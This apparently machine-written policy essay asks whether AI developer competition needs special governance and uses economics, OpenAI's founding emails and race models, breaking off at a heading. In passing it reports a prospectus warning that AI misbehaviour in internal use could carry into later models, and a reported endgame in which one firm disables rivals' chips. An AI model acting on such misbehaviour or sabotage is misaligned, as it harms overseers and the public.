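# Can competition among AI developers be governed differently from ordinary market rivalry?

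## What ordinary market rivalry is, and what governing it differently would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little help. Frontier developers are the companies that build models at or near this level. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

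AI developers compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investors' money, much as carmakers or airlines do. Unlike most car executives, some of their leaders call the competition itself dangerous, and in 2026 a few of them asked for ways to slow it down together. They worry that a company that pauses to make a system safer may lose to one that does not. Whether AI competition should have different rules depends on what the general rules of competition are and what they fail to address.

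### The ordinary rules

In market rivalry, each firm decides alone what to build, when to release it and what to charge. It does so under general law, which applies to any business and has two fairly separate purposes.

The law governs ordinary market rivalry in two main ways. First, it keeps rivals making their decisions independently. Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids rivals to restrain competition by agreement, so two airlines may not agree on their fares. How far this ban applies to agreements about safety is disputed. Antitrust law also forbids a firm to monopolize a market by improper means. Second, the law deals with harm. Under liability law, the maker of a faulty heater pays for the house it burned down, which gives manufacturers a reason to build better heaters. Product rules apply before the sale, as when a drug company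 has to prove that a medicine is safe and effective. Neither kind of law normally regulates how fast a firm invents things.

Economists mostly like this arrangement, and *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, gives the standard reasons (Corrigan, 2025). Firms competing for the same customers have to cut prices or improve their products, and one way to get ahead is to invent something. No official needs to predict which invention will succeed. Competition is already lowering prices in the AI market. Cheaper new models and contract discounts saved Anthropic's customers about $600 million, which came off the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

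Even if the goal is innovation, more competition isn't always better. Corrigan cites a widely quoted finding that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, in an upside-down U. A firm with no rivals has little reason to try anything new, but when there are too many, profits are thin and others copy each advance so quickly that research hardly pays.

### Where rivalry fails

Antitrust law exists to prevent monopoly. Corrigan's example is AT&T, which for decades ran the American long-distance telephone network almost alone. Its research arm, Bell Labs, did work that led to the semiconductor, the laser and the solar cell. But AT&T also kept the answering machine, the speakerphone and the fiber-optic cable off the market because it feared they would hurt its existing business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required the company to license more than 7,800 patents without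 charge, and economists later found a 15% rise in follow-on innovation in fields outside telecommunications. However, the monopoly's profits had paid for Bell Labs' free-ranging research. Someone who thinks certain inventions should stay in the laboratory for a while may also object less than Corrigan does to AT&T's holding products back.

More competition does not fix the next market failure, externalities, and may make it worse. An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on people outside the transaction. A steel mill and its customers may be happy with their deal while the neighbors breathe the smoke, and a mill that pays for filters has to charge more than one that doesn't. With AI, the person outside the transaction might be a patient whose hospital loses its records to an attacker using a model that someone else paid for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO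 filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus, the document offering its shares for sale, contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is fair, but it is really about securities law, which requires companies to warn only the people who buy their shares.

Liability is supposed to close this gap by making firms pay for the harm they do to outsiders, but a firm can pay only what it has. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market. Suppose that a hypothetical company worth that much runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion, but the shareholders can lose only their shares, so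 their expected loss is at most $1.75 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $3 billion would be worth its cost to the world but not to the shareholders.

Insurance often helps in such cases because an insurer that would bear the loss charges careless firms more, but it may not help here. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, since companies list remote dangers in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. It is better evidence of the limits of insurance, which depend on how much capital insurers hold. The prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and lawsuits would be impossible after the worst of those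 because no one would survive.

### The frontier developers in December 2026

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Most of its revenue comes from charging for the amount of text and other data its models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million. On November 19 it sold $81 billion of shares in the largest stock market debut on record. Before that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the prospectus. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

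OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from leaks and estimates. It earns money from subscriptions, business customers and, increasingly, advertising. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays reports that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about a fifth below the company's target. OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last a little under three years at that rate, but it has had trouble closing a $20 billion funding round. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its operating loss last quarter at $13.5 billion.

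Google is in a different position because it can pay for AI out of its other businesses. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $120 billion in the second quarter, with search and cloud services driving the growth (Lundy, *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*). Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Amazon also build large models and have older businesses that can fund them. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December. SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion in a share sale in June. The main foreign challengers are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, whose products Corrigan described in 2025 as rivaling American ones in performance and beating them on price.

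Corrigan feared that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would use their control of computing, data and distribution to squeeze out newcomers. That has not happened at the frontier so far. Former OpenAI employees founded the most valuable specialist AI company about five years ago, although its enormous computing bill suggests that Corrigan was right that newcomers would depend on the large companies for computing.

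These companies respond to one another very quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released models within three days, according to *Four AI Models in 72 Hours* (2026), from the technology news site The CODEW. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the model with test scores compared with those of Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.1. Meta's chief AI officer taunted Google, whose promised flagship was months late, with "gemini who?" (Fortune, 2026). By the end of November a new Google model was taking market share. Anthropic had meanwhile released Fable 5.2 at a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026), and OpenAI was advertising GPT-6.2 as better work at lower cost. Nobody builds such a model in three days, so the companies more likely keep models nearly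 ready and decide when to release them by watching one another.

Falling behind seems to cost AI developers money within months. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models were less useful than its rivals'. Forlini's report gives the poor reception of GPT-6.2 as one reason for OpenAI's flat revenue, but it can hardly be the main one, because revenue flattened around the end of September and the model only came out in November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, points out that Anthropic owes some of its computing payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. This gives the company another strong reason not to let its models fall behind.

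### Four departures from ordinary rivalry

The four main ways to depart from this arrangement differ in how much each firm still decides for itself and in what happens when a firm changes its mind.

The mildest form is unilateral self-restraint, where a firm gives up a profitable activity that the law allows. In 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes and gave up about $2 billion in sales a year. No other shop had to follow, and CVS could have started selling them again at any time.

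Anthropic has tried to make its own restraint harder to reverse. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust has final authority, since founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access to the company, whether or not other developers do, but will not slow down alone. On this reading, Anthropic wants the whole industry to adopt pacing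 together, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

Agreements between rivals go a step further, since each firm limits itself because the others do. Since 1968, the major American film studios have submitted their films to a ratings board run by their own trade association. No law requires this, but many cinemas would refuse films from a studio that left. Such an agreement is only as strong as its members' ability to detect and penalize cheating, and it brings rivals together in a way that creates antitrust risk.

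Firms cannot opt out of public rules that bind them all. The United States has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. A carmaker who thinks them a waste of money must still fit them, but is at no disadvantage, because every competitor bears the same cost. Carmakers still compete on price, looks, speed and comfort. A milder arrangement can also make a stricter one easier to introduce. Volvo was voluntarily fitting modern three-point belts in 1959, years before the American rule.

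Public or joint ownership goes furthest because it changes who makes the decisions. When a city owns the waterworks, no second company lays pipes down the same street, and the council sets the price and the pace of investment. That removes the temptation to skimp on safety for the sake of market share, but also the competitor who would have done the job more cheaply. Under joint ownership, several governments or the former rivals themselves make these decisions. Investors do not dismiss the idea entirely. Nolan's account of the risks in Anthropic's prospectus includes possible nationalization.

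Non-market governance, strictly speaking, covers agreements, public rules and ownership. In each, something other than a single firm's judgment determines the pace of development, the safety measures or who owns the technology. A firm's self-restraint, however sincere, is still market behavior because the firm decides alone.

None of the four is a choice between having markets and not having them. Airlines, drug companies and banks all compete under extensive safety rules that few people want to abolish. For AI, the open questions are how strict the limits should be and what they should apply to. A crash test applies to a finished car before it is sold and leaves carmakers free to develop the next one as fast as they can. Control at that stage may be too late for AI. Anthropic told its investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, and that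 misbehavior in this internal use could carry over into the training of later models. A rule that began at the point of sale would not cover a model that the company never sold. Earlier control has precedents. In the United States, the builder of a nuclear power station needs the regulator's permission before pouring the concrete for the reactor, years before there is any electricity to sell.

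## The argument that AI is too consequential for one company to dominate

A dominant airline can overcharge its passengers, but nobody worries that it will end up running the country. Some people, including the heads of AI companies, do worry about that with AI. Their case for treating AI competition differently has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could give whoever controls it decisive economic, military or political power.
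2. No single actor should hold power of that kind.
3. Market competition either ends with one winner or avoids that only through a race in which safety suffers.
4. Antitrust suits and liability claims come too late to repair the harm.

If all four are true, competition in AI needs some governance beyond the ordinary rules.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) consider what would happen if a company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can. The market for the company's models would be the entire economy, and a concentrated market would probably bring an "unprecedented accumulation of power". They present this as a scenario to prepare for, not a forecast. They also cite an estimate that generative AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth, in which case it would hardly matter who dominated the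 market.

In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, prefers a future in which power is widely spread to one in which a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In a blog post the same month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wanted "no one to have the ring" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). He was still arguing against a single superintelligence in the autumn, according to *OpenAI’s ‘Trillion AIs’ Future, as Anthropic Goes Public* (Parekh, 2026).

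The fear of a careless race also appears in OpenAI's founding documents. Corrigan, who supports antitrust and wants more competition in AI, is among those who complain that the law is too slow. He concedes that the harm may be irreparable by the time a judge rules. However, he would not accept the argument's conclusion, and accepting one of its four premises does not commit anyone to the other three.

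### What the founders wanted

The best evidence of what OpenAI's founders were thinking is their own email, which became public through a lawsuit that one of them, Elon Musk, brought against the company. In a May 2015 message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American program that built the atomic bomb, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

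Google had recently bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory. Musk later said that this gave Google perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers, and that its co-founder Larry Page did not care about safety (Fortune, 2023). He gave much the same account in court in April 2026, testifying that Google had all the money, computers and talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and that his talks with Page had convinced him to start a nonprofit (Michigan Public, 2026). By then Musk was suing OpenAI and running a competitor. The 2015 email is better evidence because it was not written for a court, although it was addressed to a wealthy potential backer.

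OpenAI's founders worried partly about safety and partly about who would be in charge. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk, who wrote in 2016 that it would be bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* includes a message in which another founder, Greg Brockman, hoped to turn the discussion toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

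Opposing a dominant company required a lot of computing power, and less than two years after setting out to stop one laboratory from getting too far ahead, OpenAI's founders were planning to get far ahead themselves. The evidence comes from emails that OpenAI (2024) selected and published to defend itself against Musk, though some are awkward for both sides. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, and he listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things the organization needed. In the same month Brockman sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to "Government project (when: ??)".

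Musk then asked for a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman emailed him that this could end with his having "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* treats the email as central to the dispute. Musk had said he did not want such control, but they answered that he might keep it anyway once the company was making real progress. They added that their freedom to resign would not restrain him, because by then the company would matter far more than any individual in it. This is a good argument against trusting any single controller, however well-meaning, and it applies equally to Altman, the founders of Anthropic and a government minister. Musk replied the same day that he had had enough, and he left the following February.

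### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised not to help anyone "unduly concentrate power". It also worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

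This was an unusual thing for a laboratory to promise, but OpenAI alone would judge whether another project was close enough and careful enough. Its founders had started it because they distrusted the project then in the lead. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the ground that advocacy alone would not be enough, so it would race until near the end and then stop. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise perfectly, two strong teams would have become one with no close competitor, so a promise meant to limit racing would have made dominance more likely.

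For some years OpenAI presented its promise to stop and assist as a real safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions it alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to weaken the temptation to deploy something catastrophic for profit. The cap was loose, since Microsoft could reportedly earn up to a hundred times its first $1 billion before further profits went to the nonprofit, as Korinek and Vipra note. Altman left the promise out of *Our principles*, where he expects only that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious problems before going further. Euronews took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

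Anthropic's founders were OpenAI employees who disliked the company's increasingly commercial direction, according to Korinek and Vipra, and in 2021 they set up a public benefit corporation with a similar mission. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI's founders had responded to the threat of Google by creating a competitor, and people who fell out with OpenAI then created competitors to it. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic toward ever more powerful models. Every founder believes that their own company is the careful one, and while founding a careful company is a reasonable response to a careless leader, it also adds a competitor to the race.

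The lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. The jury found in May 2026 only that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains, and Musk announced an appeal. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only by becoming a for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers added that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). If this defense is true, it is rather good evidence for the original worry about markets, because it means that competition forced an organization created to stay out of a commercial race to join it.

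### Whether the market ends with one winner

The market changed while Korinek and Vipra were writing about it. When they wrote their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI had a clear technological lead with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4. In a popular ranking based on users' choices between two models' answers, OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, which implies that users would prefer OpenAI's answer about 55% of the time. Musk's xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had also cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months.

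The authors still thought that the market might tip, meaning that one or a few firms would pull away and the rest would give up. Online platforms had gone through years of fierce, loss-making competition before this happened to them. Korinek and Vipra list four forces behind it:

- economies of scale and scope, which make each additional customer or use cheap once the product exists;
- network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join;
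- data feedback, in which users supply data that improves the product;
- inertia, the reluctance of users to switch.

AI has large economies of scale because a model is very expensive to train and comparatively cheap to run. Its network effects are much weaker. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but a ChatGPT user gains little when a neighbor signs up. User data helps AI developers somewhat, though it is not the main source of better models, and established developers benefit from customers' inertia.

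Rising costs could still reduce the number of developers. Suppose that a frontier model costs $1 billion to develop and that customers will pay developers a combined $10 billion more than it costs to serve them. At most ten developers can cover their development costs. If the next model costs $3 billion and the $10 billion stays the same, at most three can. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. However, the amount customers will pay has also been growing, and Korinek and Vipra did not know which would grow faster.

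Two years later the market has not tipped. Anthropic, fourth in their table, is now one of the leaders, and developers still respond to one another's releases within days. The evidence so far counts against the claim that competition soon produces a single winner, but less against the fear of a few winners, which Altman described in April. The money now needed to compete at the frontier would exclude almost everyone.

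The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that there is nothing to win. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their reasoning applies to companies. AI has no finish line like the space race's Moon landing. Developers also learn from each other's advances. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this to its models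 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, where a few makers have stayed ahead for decades. They think those leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, products and people changing jobs. This seems right about methods but less convincing about the data centers needed to use them, since those are similar to factories.

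Arbel and Tokson think the race undermines safety, and they call building superintelligence before anyone can control it "collective suicide with extra steps". They don't defend an unregulated market, but they believe ordinary commercial pressure, without political rhetoric about China, would leave developers time to test their systems, if only to avoid liability. OpenAI's early emails make this hard to accept. In February 2016, nine years before the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race", Musk was already demanding a "high sense of urgency" because DeepMind might get there first.

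### When AI builds the next AI

The most serious reply to Arbel and Tokson is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones. Korinek and Vipra call it an "intelligence feedback loop". A developer with better internal models than its competitors builds its next model sooner, then uses that model to help build the one after. In 2024 they pointed to Google's statement that AI generated over a quarter of its new code. Anthropic has since told investors that its models do more and more of its research as well.

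Whether a lead then grows or shrinks depends on whether progress gets harder faster than the AI gets better at producing it. Imagine two developers following the same path six months apart, with the first doubling of capability taking six months:

| Later doublings | What happens to the leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Each takes the same time as the one before | The leader stays twice as capable as the follower |
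| Each takes twice as long as the one before | After three and a half years the leader is only about a fifth more capable |
| Each takes half as long as the one before | Within a year the leader is almost nine times as capable and pulling away |

Capability has no agreed unit, so the figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is. A six-month lead could be trivial or overwhelming even if neither company changed its behavior.

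Arbel and Tokson expect something like the middle row. They write that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that in AI each further gain has required multiplying the computing power. But that pattern mostly describes the gains from extra computing power when the method stays the same, and an AI researcher would be looking for better methods. Their own example of o1 shows how much a new method can matter. Their argument about physical limits is stronger, because chips and power stations take years to build, however good the software is. They also expect competitors to catch up once their own systems enter the loop, but in the table the gap closes only in the middle row.

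Self-improvement may also reduce the leaks. DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's release of o1 that its approach worked. If a developer used its best model only to build the next one, competitors would have no product to study and no answers to copy. They would have to rely on departing employees and on spying, which Arbel and Tokson think would be fairly easy against private data centers.

A short lead could be enough for one company to dominate if it used the lead to stop everyone else. Arbel and Tokson say that a country could win lastingly only by disabling its competitor, which they regard as a catastrophe rather than a sensible aim. AI executives have apparently considered a company doing the same. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone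 else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. His mentioning it does not make it feasible, but it does mean that evidence of rapid copying cannot refute the premise about decisive power, since copying takes months and sabotage might be faster.

The premise is therefore unproven. Since 2023, leads in the AI market have been short and the leaders have changed, which supports a weaker version of it. But people still did most of the research during that period, and the record would be a poor guide if that changed.

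### Whether the law must be too late

An antitrust suit can't be brought until there is something to sue over. Korinek and Vipra point out that after a merger, the buyer may have absorbed the other firm's secrets before a court can separate the two. European law has rules for dominant online platforms that apply without a lawsuit, but a company must first meet the criteria for three years, and as of November 2024 ChatGPT had not existed that long. Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the company is worth.

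Corrigan argues that competition policy can start before a monopoly forms, at the points where large technology companies could squeeze out smaller ones. One of these is cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 31%, 24% and 11% of the market in early 2024. Corrigan would consider making it easier to switch between their services, separating those services from the companies' own AI work, or setting up a government-run alternative. He would also support open models, which outsiders can run and modify, and restrict companies from favoring their own AI products on their phones and app stores.

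OpenAI's history supports part of his case. The company was supposed to be a counterweight to Google, but once ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI could not afford to run it alone. In January 2023 OpenAI took $10 billion in cash and computing credits from Microsoft. In return, Corrigan reports, Microsoft got an exclusive license to use OpenAI's models and 75% of OpenAI's profits until Microsoft recovered its investment. Cheaper and more plentiful computing might have left OpenAI more independent.

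The premise that the law comes too late is therefore true of lawsuits but not of competition policy as a whole. Corrigan's measures could prevent some kinds of dominance, but they would not make a developer test a model for longer before using it, and several would bring more developers to the frontier.

### More developers or fewer

People who fear that one company will dominate AI want more developers, so that none can dictate to the others, while people who fear a race want fewer, so that each has less reason to hurry. Many people who find AI alarming have both fears, and most of the available remedies ease one but worsen the other.

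Korinek and Vipra face this problem with the feedback loop. To stop the leader from pulling away, they suggest making it share research results and give outsiders quick access to its best tools. But they also warn that efforts to increase competition "may squarely collide" with safety, because a dangerous model that anyone can download can cause harm anywhere. If the risks become serious enough, they write, society may have to give up some of the benefits of competition. OpenAI's founders had noticed the same problem within weeks of announcing the organization. In an exchange that Internal Tech Emails published, Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become "less open" as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

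Having more developers can be safer. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few companies build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. In July 2024, a fault at one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled computers in airports, hospitals and government agencies at the same time. If everyone used the same AI model, a hidden flaw in it could be considerably worse. This argument supports variety among the systems in use, but it doesn't necessarily support having many companies rush to build the next one.

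Even if all four premises were true, they would be compatible with breaking up the largest companies, merging the leading projects under public control, or leaving the number of developers alone while limiting what each may do. Altman and Brockman take the last approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they credit competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power" but still want limits on superintelligence. Choosing among these remedies requires knowing how much an additional competitor lowers safety and whether anyone can be trusted to run a merged project, and the premises don't establish either.

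### Internet search and nuclear weapons

Internet search fits the premises about markets and courts well. Many search engines competed in the 1990s, and Google won. The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, after it had dominated the business for well over a decade. Almost four years later, a judge ruled that it had broken antitrust law, partly by paying billions of dollars to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Yet hardly anyone concluded that search was too important for market rivalry. Google had considerable power to overcharge advertisers and influence what people read, but it could not overrule a government. Without the premise about decisive power, a market with one winner and a slow court justifies only better antitrust law.

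Google's search profits also helped pay for the computers and researchers that frightened OpenAI's founders in 2015. Earlier action against Google's search business, an ordinary monopoly, might have given the founders less to fear, which lends some support to Corrigan's argument.

Nuclear weapons are the opposite case, since nobody doubts their power. In 1946 Congress gave a public commission control of the material and the factories, so no company could dominate and antitrust law hardly mattered. But states raced each other instead. The American monopoly ended with the Soviet test of August 1949, which Soviet spies had helped to bring forward, and the world's stockpile eventually reached about 70,000 warheads. Arbel and Tokson could fairly cite this as a lead that looked decisive but lasted only four years. It ended partly because the United States chose not to use its monopoly to stop the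 Soviet program by force, and a different government might have chosen otherwise.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear powers and calls on all other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. Few people would call this fair, but it has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. A similar arrangement for AI would be harder to set up because ordinary customers want AI for tasks such as writing software and summarizing contracts, while governments could ban civilian sales of nuclear weapons without depriving anyone of a useful product. Nuclear weapons also limit the power a country could gain from AI. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks that a hostile AI could attack, so even a large lead in AI might not let one country dictate to another. That is little protection against a company gaining too much power over its own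 country, which is closer to what Sutskever and Brockman feared in 2017.

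## When competition lowers safety and when it raises it

Whether AI would be safer with more developers or fewer depends on how an additional competitor changes the precautions that all developers take. Economists and AI researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their results conflict, partly because people use the phrase "AI race" for at least four different problems.

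### Four problems with different remedies

Externalities can arise without a race, since even a firm with no competitors may neglect the harm it does to outsiders. Liability or a safety rule may help, but changing the number of firms does little.

In a race for a prize, much of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, so a firm can lose the whole market because of a short delay. Such races can be harmless. When two drug companies race to patent the same molecule, they duplicate some work, but patients get the medicine sooner. If the firms start skipping safety tests, one remedy is to make finishing first less valuable.

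The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both about whether rivals can be careful together. The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The table shows one firm's payoffs in each game, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms are careful | 3 | 3 |
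| The firm hurries while its rival is careful | 4 | 2 |
| The firm is careful while its rival hurries | 0 | 0 |
| Both firms hurry | 1 | 1 |

In the dilemma, a firm scores one point more by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore hurry and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. A promise to be careful won't change this unless the penalty for breaking it is more than one point. A court could impose that penalty. If the two firms face each other repeatedly, the rival could also impose it by retaliating.

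In the stag hunt, a firm that expects its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. With these numbers, it must think this more likely than not, because care yields 3p on average, where p is the probability that the rival is careful, while hurrying yields 2p + (1 − p). No one has to punish firms that hurry, and a trustworthy inspector might be enough to give each firm confidence that the other is being careful.

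The two games differ only in a firm's payoff for hurrying alone. That payoff could be 4 if speed wins the market, or 2 if hurrying is likely to ruin the firm along with everyone else. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about which game the companies are playing. For this reason, an online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers enter their own probability of doom.

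At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would support a pause that every rival was certain to join. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a puzzle about coordination. Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt, but Amodei's worry about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma better, because in a stag hunt anyone who expects the others to comply will comply without being forced.

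### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

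Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε.

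1. Its score rises by ε. Because capabilities are spread evenly over a range of width μ, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, while another team's victory is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain is (ε/μ) × se.
3. The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its project is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
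4. In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the gain equals the loss. Hence se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). Safety cannot exceed 1, so s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

This matches the formula in the paper, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. If all the teams were more careful than this, the gain in step 2 would exceed the loss in step 3, and each team would gradually reduce its precautions. This is a race to the bottom, although in this model it normally stops before safety reaches zero.

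With μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, two teams choose s = 1 and there is no risk. Three teams choose s = 2/3, and five choose s = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The two-team result is fragile because it lies on the boundary of full safety, so raising enmity to 0.6 creates a 17% risk. Skill also has a large effect, since doubling μ cuts the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams or reducing the enmity between them, for example through joint projects, would usually help. They are less hopeful about changing μ, which depends mostly on the technology, but suggest favoring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

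Their most surprising result concerns information. They also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With the same μ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by neglecting safety. If every team turns out to be weak, the winner will be one that neglected safety.

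When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from a close contest. The runner-up could overtake by dropping some precautions, and the leader prevents this by dropping enough of its own that overtaking would require more risk than victory is worth. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

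In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing, but which of the other two cases is safer depends on the parameter values. Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble on safety.

### Why the models disagree about numbers

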